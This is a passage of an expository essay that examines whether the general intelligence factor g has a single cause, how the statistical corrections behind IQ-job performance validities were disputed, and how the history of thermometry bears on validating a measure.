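The abilities correlate because each includes the same sum. If the limits are equally variable, any two abilities correlate 1.04/2.04, or 0.51. Van der Maas and colleagues found correlations close to 0.5 in 1,000 simulated people, and a single-factor model fitted them well. When they replaced the mutual help with a correlation of 0.5 between the limits, as one would expect under a g theory, the results looked the same. Without mutual help or correlated limits, the correlations were close to zero.

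The sum of the limits isn't a g in Spearman's sense. One person may have a high sum because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language, so two people with equal scores needn't share any particular strength.

Mutualism also fits a finding about development. In a study from 1949, test performance in the first three years of life had almost no correlation with performance at 18. In the model, the final levels depend on the limits, not on the starting levels or growth rates, so early scores should predict little. But a g theorist might reply that the early tests measured something different from the later ones, since infants can't take vocabulary tests.

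### Overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of overlap but replace the random sampling with a more specific account. They argue that most test items require some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer, as well as processes specific to verbal or spatial items. Many kinds of test require the executive processes, so scores on those tests correlate.

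In their model, a person must meet every kind of demand that an item makes, and the probabilities of meeting each one multiply. Suppose two people have a 0.9 and a 0.6 chance of handling the verbal part of an item. If both have a 0.95 chance of handling the executive part, their chances of solving the item are 0.86 and 0.57. If both have only a 0.3 chance, these drop to 0.27 and 0.18. The verbal difference then matters much less, because both people usually fail the executive part. This would explain why g accounts for more of the variance among people with low scores than among people with high ones. A model in which a single ability simply adds to every score wouldn't predict that pattern.

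On this theory, g results from the correlations rather than causing them, much as socioeconomic status summarises income and education without producing them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) say that proposing a general factor creates an "illusion of explanation", and recommend treating IQ as an index of specific abilities.

Of the three rivals to g theory, process overlap theory is the closest to it. If a few executive processes affect nearly every test, then the scores have several common causes. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) makes a similar case. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many common causes there are. Kovacs and Conway point out that different tests of executive processes correlate rather weakly with one another, which suggests that no single process underlies them.

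### Whether test makers created the correlations

These theories all treat the positive correlations as a fact about people. Shalizi suspects that test makers helped produce them through the loop described earlier, in which new tests must agree with the existing factor. He guesses that by now no test would be accepted as an intelligence test unless it correlated well with Wechsler's, however much intelligence it required in the ordinary sense. This description fits Terman's rule well, since he kept the tasks that high scorers on his own scale passed.

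Dalliard answers in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that many test batteries came from psychologists who wanted to get away from g. The 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson battery was based on the view that g is a statistical artefact, and its manual uses nine broad abilities to interpret scores instead. Yet its 29 subtests all correlate positively with one another, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73. When Carroll reanalysed them, g accounted for 59% of the variance that the common factors explained. The Cognitive Assessment System was designed to measure four separate processes, but it also yielded a general factor, which a joint analysis couldn't distinguish from the general factor in a later version of the Woodcock-Johnson.

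Jean Piaget's tasks are perhaps the best example, because he designed them to study how all children develop rather than to rank them. When 150 children completed 27 of these tasks, a general factor emerged, and their scores agreed closely with their scores on Wechsler's scale. The sample had unusually many children with mild intellectual disabilities, which tends to inflate correlations, but probably not enough to produce the whole pattern.

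Kovacs and Conway reject a single cause for the general factor, but they also reject the claim that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists selected tests that do. Psychologists never required working memory tests to correlate in order to count as valid, and these tests also correlate positively.

Dalliard is therefore right that selection can't be the whole explanation for the positive manifold. It is less clear how far the pattern extends beyond the kinds of tasks psychologists give in testing sessions. Dalliard sets aside Howard Gardner's "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence", the skill of dancers and athletes, as a talent with little intellectual content. Excluding it may be a sensible use of the word "intelligence", but it also removes a likely counterexample by definition.

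As the ten-ability battery showed, even a positive manifold with no exceptions wouldn't imply a single cause. In his Cato Unbound essay *The Fundamental Intuition*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer adds a reason to expect positive correlations between tests that draw on the same abilities, however many there are. Ability tests have questions with correct answers, so no test favours people who lack an ability.

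### The same general factor from different batteries

If g were only an artefact of the tests in a particular battery, different batteries should give different general factors. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues tested this in *Just one g* (2004) with 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their spouses and relatives. The participants took 42 tests from three separately built batteries, and all 861 correlations among the tests were positive. Johnson and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to each battery, with its own group factors and its own g. The estimated correlations among the three g factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries.

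This is better evidence than earlier studies had offered. Some of them had computed g from the same tests by several methods and found that the results correlated at 0.93 or higher. Johnson and colleagues note that such high correlations follow from a theorem that any two positively weighted sums of many positively correlated scores will correlate almost perfectly.

Dalliard takes the agreement between batteries as evidence against Thomson, whose model supposedly implies a different g for each set of tests. But it implies this only if the batteries draw on different pools of abilities. Suppose tests 1 and 3 from the table form one battery, tests 2 and 4 form another, and each battery has its own g. The squared correlation between the two g factors is then the product of two correlations across the batteries, divided by the product of the two correlations within them:

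(0.72 × 0.42) / (0.63 × 0.48) = 1

The factors from different batteries agree perfectly, even though the scores come from 10,000 independent abilities. Mutualism also produces perfect agreement when all abilities strengthen one another equally, because any two abilities then correlate to the same degree, whether or not they belong to the same battery.

The result of *Just one g* is therefore strong evidence that the general factor is a stable summary of test scores, but it can't show that the factor has a single cause. The result also counts against Shalizi's remark that general factors from different batteries would agree only by luck. Test scores agree less well than the estimated factors because they also reflect error and specific abilities. According to Dalliard, full-scale scores from different IQ tests typically correlate at around 0.8.

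The batteries were also a little narrower than their designers had intended. Johnson and colleagues left out tests of originality, drawing and social perception, among others, to save time and avoid duplication. They dropped a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. These are ordinary reasons, but the omitted tests might have been the least likely to fit a general factor.

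Finding a stable factor also doesn't establish what it should be called. Psychologists often regard Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns, as the purest measure of g. In this sample it loaded 0.67 on the general factor, while the three vocabulary tests loaded 0.81 or 0.82, although the participants took a modified form of Raven's test. *More than just 1 g* describes the puzzle more broadly. The group factor closest to g is reasoning about new problems, but the individual tests closest to g are those that depend on acquired knowledge. These findings could support calling the factor either "reasoning" or "knowledge".

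### Gould's charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification. He argued that they had turned a vague, socially defined idea into a thing with a location in the brain, and then ranked people by how much of it they had. Gould pointed out that g fits two opposite explanations equally well. People might do well on most tests because they were born smarter, or because they grew up with enough food, books and good schools.

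Gould also argued on mathematical grounds that factors are like axes drawn through a cloud of points. The analyst can rotate the axes without losing any information, and one position gives a large g while another gives several separate abilities and no g. Turkheimer likewise compares g to longitude, which is useful for locating places but is not a physical feature of the Earth.

Carroll replied that factor analysts treat factors as sources of variance, not as physical things, and that the idea that a factor causes anything is a hypothesis for further research. He also argued that the best rotation is the one that shows most clearly which tests measure which abilities. In that rotation the abilities usually correlate, so g reappears when the abilities themselves are factor-analyzed.

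This is a good answer to the claim that g disappears, but it doesn't provide a cause. Carroll also defends factor analysis by noting that it can recover a general factor from artificial correlations built with one. It's more important to check whether the method also finds a general factor in correlations built without one, and it does in Thomson's model. Carroll warns that a g drawn from mostly verbal tests may lean towards verbal ability, and notes that psychologists still disagree about whether g is one trait or a composite. He defends the careful use of g as a summary, and Gould's charge was too sweeping on that point.

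Dalliard argues that a composite can be real, and gives the example of height, which is the sum of many bone lengths. *G Factor Thoughts*, by jordantgh, makes the same comparison and adds that measuring legs, torso and head separately wouldn't make height any less real. So Thomson's model doesn't refute g, if g is a dimension on which people differ. But being tall doesn't cause a person to have long legs. If g is like height, it can describe people and predict outcomes, perhaps including success at work, without explaining why someone who is good at vocabulary is also good at mental rotation.

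### Reaction times, genes and the brain

Evidence for a common cause would be more convincing if it came from outside the test battery. Jensen thought g might be the speed or efficiency of the brain, so psychologists looked for correlations between IQ and reaction times, such as how quickly people respond to a light. These tasks share little content with a vocabulary test, and the need to work fast can't explain the whole connection. Jensen reported, in a passage Dalliard quotes, that choice reaction time correlates more with an untimed vocabulary test than with a test of clerical checking speed.

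The correlations are small, however. Kovacs and Conway report that very simple tasks correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, which means they share under 9% of their variance with it. In one review they cite, such tasks each correlated with g but not with one another. Several processes contributing separately would produce this pattern, whereas a single underlying speed should make the tasks correlate. In another study, people's slowest reactions predicted g almost twice as well as their fastest ones, which suggests lapses of attention more than slow nerves. Reaction times are still reasonably independent evidence that IQ tests measure more than schooling, but they point to several causes.

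Genetic studies offer stronger evidence that different abilities share causes. Heritability alone is weak evidence of this, because a sum of heritable things is itself heritable, as in Shalizi's example of adding a person's height to the level of fat in their blood. But Dalliard cites studies in which the genetic influences on different abilities correlate close to 1. If the 10,000 abilities in the example above were separately and equally heritable, the genetic correlation between tests 1 and 2 would be only 0.72, the same as their ordinary correlation. If the studies' estimates are accurate, Thomson's simplest model is wrong and the same genes affect many abilities, though there could be thousands of such genes that act in different ways.

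Dalliard lists small to moderate correlations between g and brain size, grey and white matter volume, and nerve conduction speed. These measures share no content or format with a written test, but whether they count as independent outcomes depends partly on how researchers chose them. Suppose a team scans 100 people, computes 100 brain measures unrelated to intelligence, and keeps those that correlate with IQ beyond 0.2 in either direction. About five will pass by chance. Presenting them as biological support for IQ would be circular, because the team used IQ to select them.

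Repeating the study with new people removes the accidental correlations, and Dalliard describes those on the list as well replicated. But a replicated correlate of IQ is only a correlate of whatever the IQ test measures. If the employer in the earlier example had scanned the applicants, the scans might have revealed brain features that correlate with skill at written problems, but the label "competence" would have been no more accurate. A brain measure is better evidence when researchers use a theory to choose it in advance, or when it also predicts intelligent behaviour outside the tests.

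Imaging studies have not located g in the brain. According to Kovacs and Conway, a review of these studies found no area that was active in all of them, although frontal and parietal areas were active in most. Another study found that general factors from different test batteries can have different correlates in grey matter. This is surprising if the factors are the same thing, given how closely they agree statistically.

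One of the more promising candidates is the integrity of the white matter that connects brain regions, which explains about 10% of the variance in g. Spearman predicted that holding the true common cause fixed would make the correlations between tests vanish. Two tests that each load 0.8 on g correlate 0.64, and if white matter affects them only through g, they would still correlate about 0.62 among people with equally intact white matter.

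## Intelligence scores and success at work

School grades resemble intelligence tests too closely to show much about what the tests measure. Job performance looks like a more independent outcome, since few jobs consist of short problems with known answers. Psychologists often defend the tests by citing a correlation of about 0.5 between scores and job performance. The best-known version of that figure, 0.51, is the result of applying two statistical corrections to an average observed correlation of 0.28.

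### How 0.28 became 0.51

Most of the data came from the US Employment Service, which conducted more than 700 studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) over several decades. The battery's general score combines tests of vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space. In most of the studies, researchers tested current workers and asked their supervisors to rate their work on a standard form. The employers hadn't used the scores in hiring, so the test couldn't have caused the outcome by deciding who got the job.

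The psychologist John Hunter analysed 515 of these studies in 1983, and a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and Hunter of 19 ways to choose employees made the result famous. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) retrace Hunter's calculation in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The average correlation for jobs of medium complexity was 0.28. Hunter raised it to 0.36 to allow for unreliable ratings, and then to 0.51 because workers' scores cover a narrower range than applicants' scores.

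The first correction starts from the fact that two supervisors often rate the same worker differently. If their disagreement is random error, it weakens the correlation between the ratings and everything else. Dividing by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which here means the correlation between two supervisors' ratings, estimates what the correlation would be without the error. With an observed correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.52:

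0.25 / √0.52 = 0.35

The second correction is for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among those hired, which shrinks the correlation. Thorndike's formula for direct restriction, where the employer selected people on the test itself, uses u, the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among applicants:

corrected r = (r/u) / √(1 + r²(1/u² − 1))

If u is 0.67, the 0.35 (0.347 before rounding) becomes 0.518/1.071, or about 0.48.

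Both corrections are sound if their inputs are right, since an employer does want to know how well a test works among applicants. But researchers usually had to estimate the inputs, and an observed correlation of 0.25 can end up almost anywhere between 0.28 and 0.48:

| Reliability of ratings | No range restriction | u = 0.86 | u = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
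| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Researchers have defended all of these values. Hunter used a reliability of 0.60 and a range restriction ratio of 0.67, while a National Academy of Sciences panel that reviewed the GATB in 1989 preferred a reliability of 0.80 and made no correction for range.

### What supervisors agree about

Neither correction depends on whether the ratings measure job performance. Reliability is only agreement, and supervisors can agree because they share a bias. Suppose every supervisor's rating is

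rating = 0.52P + 0.5F + noise

where P is how well the person does the job and F is how fluently they talk. Let P and F be independent and standardised. Two supervisors' ratings then correlate 0.52² + 0.5², or 0.52. Now take a test that measures fluency with a weight of 0.5 and has nothing to do with P. It correlates 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the ratings, and the corrections turn this into 0.35 and then 0.48. Its correlation with job performance is zero.

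The corrected correlation can also understate how well a test predicts performance. A test that measures P with a weight of 0.48, and doesn't measure fluency, has a correlation of 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.25 with the same ratings. Its correlation with performance is 0.48 among the workers and, if u is again 0.67, 0.63 among applicants. So an employer who sees a corrected correlation of 0.48 could have a useless test or a better one than the figure suggests.

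### Richardson and Norgate's critique

In *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, Richardson and Norgate (2015) argue that intelligence tests depend heavily on evidence from job performance, because the other usual criteria, school achievement and occupational level, are not independent of the tests. They point out that hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between test scores and job performance, and that statistical corrections roughly doubled them. The original studies used many different tests, including reading tests and university admission tests, and some dated from the 1920s. Few reported the reliability of their ratings or the range of scores among applicants.

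They also doubt supervisors' ratings of job performance. Studies have found that workers' height and facial attractiveness influence what supervisors think of their work, as does unconscious ethnic bias. In one analysis of salespeople, general cognitive ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with sales.

Richardson and Norgate suggest that confidence, motivation and anxiety could affect both test scores and work, and so explain at least part of the correlation between them. This is plausible. They cite a correlation of −0.33 between test anxiety and test performance. If anxiety harmed job performance just as much, it would produce a correlation of only 0.11 (0.33 × 0.33) between test scores and job performance. A single cause would have to correlate 0.5 with both test scores and ratings to produce a correlation of 0.25. Several causes together could produce a correlation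 that large, but Richardson and Norgate don't show that they do.

They also dispute the claim that tests predict performance better in more complex jobs. Hunter's corrected correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.58 across five groups of jobs, but the range was only 0.17 to 0.28 in 264 later GATB studies. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to 467 of the original technical reports and found that observed correlations with supervisors' ratings still rose with job complexity, from 0.20 in simple jobs to 0.27 in medium ones and 0.28 in complex ones.

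Richardson and Norgate conclude that the validity of IQ tests remains an open question. They are right that a corrected correlation of 0.5 with supervisors' ratings is weak evidence about what the tests measure. But their criticism of those ratings can't show that the tests fail to predict good work, because bad ratings could make the relationship look weaker than it is.

### From 0.51 to 0.31, and lower

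Sackett and colleagues accept that tests predict ratings and dispute only how well. Their main objection concerns range restriction. If an employer hires by interview and tests the new employees later, their scores will be less spread out than those of all applicants only to the extent that interview results correlate with the test. Suppose that correlation is 0.50, about the highest Sackett and colleagues found between different selection methods, and the employer hires the top 30% of applicants. The spread of test scores then falls only to 0.90 of its original size. To reach Hunter's 0.67, the interview would have to correlate about 0.87 with the test, and so be almost an intelligence test itself.

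Hunter had no data on the applicants for each job, so he pooled workers from all the jobs and treated the spread of their scores as the applicants' spread. Sackett and colleagues rejected this correction and corrected only for unreliable ratings. They also combined the GATB studies with European and British ones, and their validity estimate was 0.31 instead of 0.51. Cognitive tests fell from near the top of the ranking, and structured interviews became the best single predictor.

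In their reply, *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) defend Hunter's comparison group. The Employment Service used the GATB to guide unemployed people towards all kinds of work, so the whole workforce was arguably the right pool of applicants. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) also criticise the decision to leave out the correction.

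Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, add that cognitive tests show similar correlations whether researchers test applicants or current employees, which suggests similar range restriction in both groups. Sackett's team replies in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023) that this comparison combines studies in which the employer ignored applicants' scores with studies in which the employer used them. In one older review, the observed correlation was 0.34 for current employees, 0.30 for applicants whose scores the employer ignored, and only 0.26 for applicants selected partly on the test, the group in which one would expect the most restriction.

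The reply also takes Salgado and Moscoso's new estimate of u for the GATB studies, 0.77, and adjusts it to 0.86, because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce. Putting 0.86 into Thorndike's formula raises Hunter's 0.36 to about 0.41. If that estimate is right, Hunter corrected far too much, but making no correction slightly underestimates validity. Sackett's team accepts this in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) and calls the resulting underestimate modest.

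Newer data give even lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis co-written by Sackett, covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that the share of variance explained fell from 42.3% in the highest historical corrected estimates to 2.6% in contemporary ones (correlations of about 0.65 and 0.16). They attribute the decline to rising education and to employers using degrees as a stand-in for mental ability, which makes the applicants for a given job more alike than they used to be. If so, the low recent figures don't mean that ability has stopped mattering at work.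 Cucina and Hayes find the decline puzzling because jobs have become more complex, and tests are supposed to predict better in complex jobs. They and several other critics of the re-estimate returned to the dispute in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

### Whether supervisors reward what the tests reward

Most of this debate is about how well tests predict supervisors' ratings, but whether the validation is circular depends on why tests predict them. Supervisors might take a good vocabulary or a well-written report as a sign of competence. They might also expect more of graduates and give them the assignments that lead to good ratings. Either way, the ratings would partly reflect schooling, which also raises test scores, so scores and ratings would correlate even if schooling did not improve anyone's work.

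Some evidence supports this kind of overlap. Richardson and Norgate cite research in which supervisors' ratings correlated 0.3 with written tests of job knowledge but hardly at all with samples of the actual work. Cucina and Hayes report a less extreme result: an observed correlation of 0.20 between ratings and work simulations in six studies with 2,991 people. That is still low for two measures of how well someone does a job.

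Schmidt and Hunter explain the role of job knowledge differently. In a passage that Econlib (2013) quotes, they argue that people perform badly when they don't know what they should be doing, and that learning this depends strongly on general mental ability. In one experiment that Richardson and Norgate describe, ability accounted for 12% of the variance in performance, entirely through job knowledge. That result fits Schmidt and Hunter's account, but it would also be consistent with well-schooled people being better at learning from manuals, whatever their intelligence.

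In the data Cucina and Hayes present, tests of verbal reasoning correlated 0.14 with supervisors' ratings, while tests of quantitative reasoning correlated 0.20. This is mild evidence against verbal fluency being the main link between tests and ratings, since verbal tests should then predict ratings best. The evidence is only mild because the studies covered different jobs and a written reasoning test doesn't measure how well someone talks. Direct evidence about schooling and credentials is harder to find. Studies of bias in ratings have concentrated on traits such as appearance and ethnicity, and Sackett and colleagues concede that psychologists know little about the construct validity of supervisors' ratings.

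### Outcomes that supervisors don't rate

A better test for circularity is to replace the ratings. Salgado and Moscoso separated the GATB studies by outcome, and the table below gives their results for jobs of medium complexity. The last column shows each observed correlation divided by the square root of the outcome's reliability, without the disputed correction for range restriction.

| Outcome | People | Observed correlation | Reliability | Corrected for unreliability only |
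|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training grades | 2,235 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Instructors' ratings | 3,336 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Work samples | 562 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Supervisors' ratings | 17,977 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Production records | 357 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.24 |

The correlation is highest for training grades, the outcome most like school, and lowest for production records, which count a worker's output. We would expect this order if the correlations came partly from content that the tests share with the outcomes. But the correlation of 0.21 with output is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, and it can't come from a supervisor's impression. In simple jobs, the correlation with production records was 0.12, which is very small but clearly above zero in a sample of 1,222 people.

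The order has other possible explanations. Jobs that keep production records differ from jobs that don't, and output may depend on a worker's machine or shift and may cover only part of the job. So the comparison can't show how much shared content contributes to the higher correlations.

Military studies provide the strongest evidence that the tests' ability to predict job performance doesn't depend on supervisors' opinions. In a hands-on test, soldiers carry out tasks from their job while an examiner scores each one. Cucina and Hayes report that scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test correlated 0.44 with hands-on performance in a meta-analysis of four branches of the US military, after a correction for range restriction. In separate studies that Hunter collected, ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, after a correction for unreliability only.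 If supervisors' prejudices were the main reason the tests predict job performance, the correlation should have been lower with hands-on tests than with ratings, but it was higher.

Some of the larger correlations deserve less weight. In the US Army's Project A, ability correlated 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency and 0.63 with core technical proficiency, but only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers. The two proficiency scores included written tests of job and training knowledge, so part of the two higher correlations came from comparing one written test with another.

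People taking a hands-on test also know that an examiner is watching, and they probably try harder than they would on an ordinary day. Someone who stays calm and follows instructions well may do better on both the written test and the hands-on one. The most surprising result comes from handgun shooting, a task that involves almost no words. Among 14,892 people, reasoning scores correlated 0.27, after corrections, with accuracy at hitting a stationary target. Shared schoolwork seems unlikely to explain this correlation, although motivation or attention might.

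Death depends even less on an examiner's judgement. In 1947 Scotland tested nearly all its eleven-year-olds, and in 2017 Catherine Calvin, Ian Deary and colleagues reported on deaths among about 65,000 of them up to age 79. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with about a 25% lower risk of dying from coronary heart disease and about a 19% lower risk of dying from injury. The children took the test decades before most of the deaths and before any of them had a credential or a supervisor.

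Death isn't measured by a test, so these results are good evidence that the scores reflect more than skill at tests, but weaker evidence that they reflect intelligence. A child's health could affect both their test score and how long they live. Higher scorers also tended to get more education and safer, better-paid work. An earlier meta-analysis by Calvin's group found that adjusting for the family's social position in childhood changed the link between test scores and mortality very little, which counts against the simplest explanation, that richer children both score higher and live longer. Adjusting for education reduced the link by about half, but this result is ambiguous. Intelligent people may live longer because they get more education, or schools may have given better opportunities to children who happened to test well.

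### Useful predictions from an uncertain measure

An employer can benefit from a test without resolving any of this. If scores and performance both follow the normal curve and correlate 0.51, about 67% of applicants with above-average scores will be above-average workers. With a correlation of 0.31 the share is 60%, and with 0.22 it is 57%, compared with 50% for hiring at random. For a company that hires hundreds of people a year, even the smallest of these advantages may be worth the cost of an hour's test. But the savings would be smaller than advocates once hoped. Hunter and Schmidt had estimated that universal testing would save the US economy $80 billion a year.

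The percentages would be the same if the test measured confidence, good schooling or childhood health, so they can't show that it measures intelligence. Shooting accuracy and mortality rule out the narrowest alternative, that the tests predict only the opinions of people who value the same schoolwork, but they do much less to distinguish intelligence from health, attention or motivation.

The difference matters in practice when conditions change. Richardson and Norgate cite a study in which the correlation between IQ and job performance was substantially weaker in China and the Middle East, where people attribute success at school and work more to effort. An employer who knew only that the test predicted job performance in Ohio could not have foreseen this.

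## Thermometers, and three accounts of how a measure is validated

None of the outcomes discussed so far, from school grades to mortality, clearly separates intelligence from the things that tend to go with it. Early investigators of heat had a similar problem. They couldn't see temperature directly, their first standard was the unreliable human sense of hot and cold, and they could check a thermometer only against other thermometers. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, describes how physicists had largely solved the problem by the middle of the nineteenth century.

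### The problem of checking a thermometer

An instrument maker marks the height of a mercury column as 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divides the gap into equal steps. The marks in between are right only if mercury expands evenly with temperature. To check this, the maker would have to compare the column's height with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Measuring a hidden quantity requires a law that connects it to a visible one, but nobody can test that law without measuring the hidden quantity.

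The choice of fluid makes a large difference to a thermometer's readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, compares three thermometers that all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to calculate the true temperature of a mixture of water. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to a temperature halfway between the two. His scale ran from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling, so the mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, and De Luc concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers.

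However, his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected this assumption and thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that they were cooler. Settling the dispute would have required measuring how much heat water absorbs per degree, which would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

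### From touch to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. Someone who has held one hand in hot water and the other in cold will find that the same lukewarm water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The fluid in a thermoscope, a thermometer without a numbered scale, stands at the same height anywhere in that water. People had accepted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when things felt hotter, but they came to trust the fluid over their hands when the two disagreed. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each new standard builds on an earlier one and also corrects it.

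Investigators knew heat by touch, and without touch they would have had no reason to connect heat with the height of a fluid. The thermoscope added a reading that didn't depend on what the observer had touched before, but Akbay notes that it responded to air pressure as well as temperature.

To put numbers on a thermoscope, investigators needed fixed points, which are conditions that always occur at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman still kept his own standard. Early proposals included melting butter, the greatest heat of summer and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. An investigator could check a proposal by seeing whether a thermoscope stopped at the same height every time, without knowing how any fluid expands.

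Even boiling water was a poor fixed point. According to NYU's slides, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.000°C in a metal vessel but at 101.232°C in a glass one. De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water boil at too low a temperature, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove it. The purified water didn't boil until 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead, and later measurements showed that steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water below was above 105°C. Around 1880 John Aitken found that steam could cool below 100°C without condensing if the air contained no dust, so the steam point had seemed fixed partly because ordinary air is dusty.

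With fixed points, 0 and 100 meant the same temperatures in London as in Paris. But the alcohol and mercury thermometers above agreed at both points and still differed by six degrees in between.

### Regnault's test of mercury and air

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He called this property comparability. Some of the readings he published in 1847 are below, in degrees Celsius.

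| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees at the highest temperature because the glass around the mercury expands too. Mercury expands only about seven times as much as glass, so changing the glass noticeably changes the reading. Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury, so the glass affects an air thermometer's reading far less. When Regnault filled air thermometers with air at different densities, their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

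His test relied on one principle, that a body can't have two temperatures at once. It was better than De Luc's test because it could count against a type of thermometer whichever theory of heat was right, and it did count against mercury. But Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that the test didn't prove air correct. If air expanded unevenly, so that every air thermometer read 46 in a bath that was truly at 50, they would all still agree. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from Regnault's air thermometer by almost three degrees near 320°C, and comparability can't establish which gas is right when thermometers using the same gas agree with each other.

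### A definition independent of any fluid

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He started from Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which take in heat at a high temperature, do some work and release heat at a lower temperature. Carnot had argued that the efficiency of a perfectly reversible engine depends only on the two temperatures and not on what the engine contains. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat such an engine takes in to the heat it gives out:

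T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

For example, suppose a perfect engine takes in 1,366 units of heat at the temperature of boiling water and releases 1,000 at the temperature of melting ice. Boiling water is then 1.366 times as hot as melting ice. If the gap between them is 100 degrees, melting ice is at 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and James Joule instead forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but real gases usually cool slightly. Joule and Thomson used the amount of cooling to calculate how far a real gas thermometer departs from the absolute scale. According to NYU's slides, they found that an air thermometer was off by at most about 0.04 degrees between 0 and 100°C and read 0.41 degrees too low at 300°C. All air thermometers shared this error, so Regnault could not have detected it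 with his method, which revealed only errors that differed from one air thermometer to another.

The small size of these errors is weaker evidence for the air thermometer than it seems. Thomson had proposed a different absolute scale in 1848, on which an air-thermometer reading of 200 would have been about 180. He switched to the 1854 definition partly because it agreed closely with the air thermometer, so that agreement can't count as independent support for the air thermometer. Thermometers filled with different gases provide better evidence. They need different corrections but must give the same temperature once corrected, and Thomson couldn't guarantee that by choosing a convenient definition.

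The corrections were also circular at first. A formula from 1887 describes a real gas by

pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

Here p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, p₀ the standard pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. To find the absolute temperature T, a physicist needs φ, which depends on T. Physicists therefore put the uncorrected air temperature into φ, calculated a better T, and repeated the process with the new value. Near 300°C and at standard pressure, φ is about 0.00013, so starting with a temperature that is wrong by one degree changes the result by about 0.0004 degrees. Each round therefore removes nearly all of the error from the round before. By contrast, when Terman used his own scale to choose its tasks, nothing in the procedure reduced the scale's errors.

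### When did thermometry escape the circle?

Psychologists and philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a measure valid, and each gives a different answer.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct's validity comes from the network of laws in which it occurs, and thermometry escaped the circle gradually as its network grew. Physicists can speak of the temperature of both the sun and a room, although they measure the two in completely different ways, because one theory connects the measurements. Cronbach and Meehl also imagine a researcher who finds a strong factor in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities. The researcher decides that it measures skill with words, and then learns that low scorers misread complex directions and are easily fooled by bad arguments. These findings fit the interpretation, but the researcher has to give it up when a block puzzle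 with instructions given in mime turns out to load strongly on the same factor. On this account, the circle is broken by a successful prediction that could have turned out false, about something quite unlike the original tests.

When such a prediction fails, the researcher may change the theory instead of the test. Cronbach and Meehl allow this but require new data to test the revised theory, because otherwise the researcher could keep adjusting the theory to fit any result.

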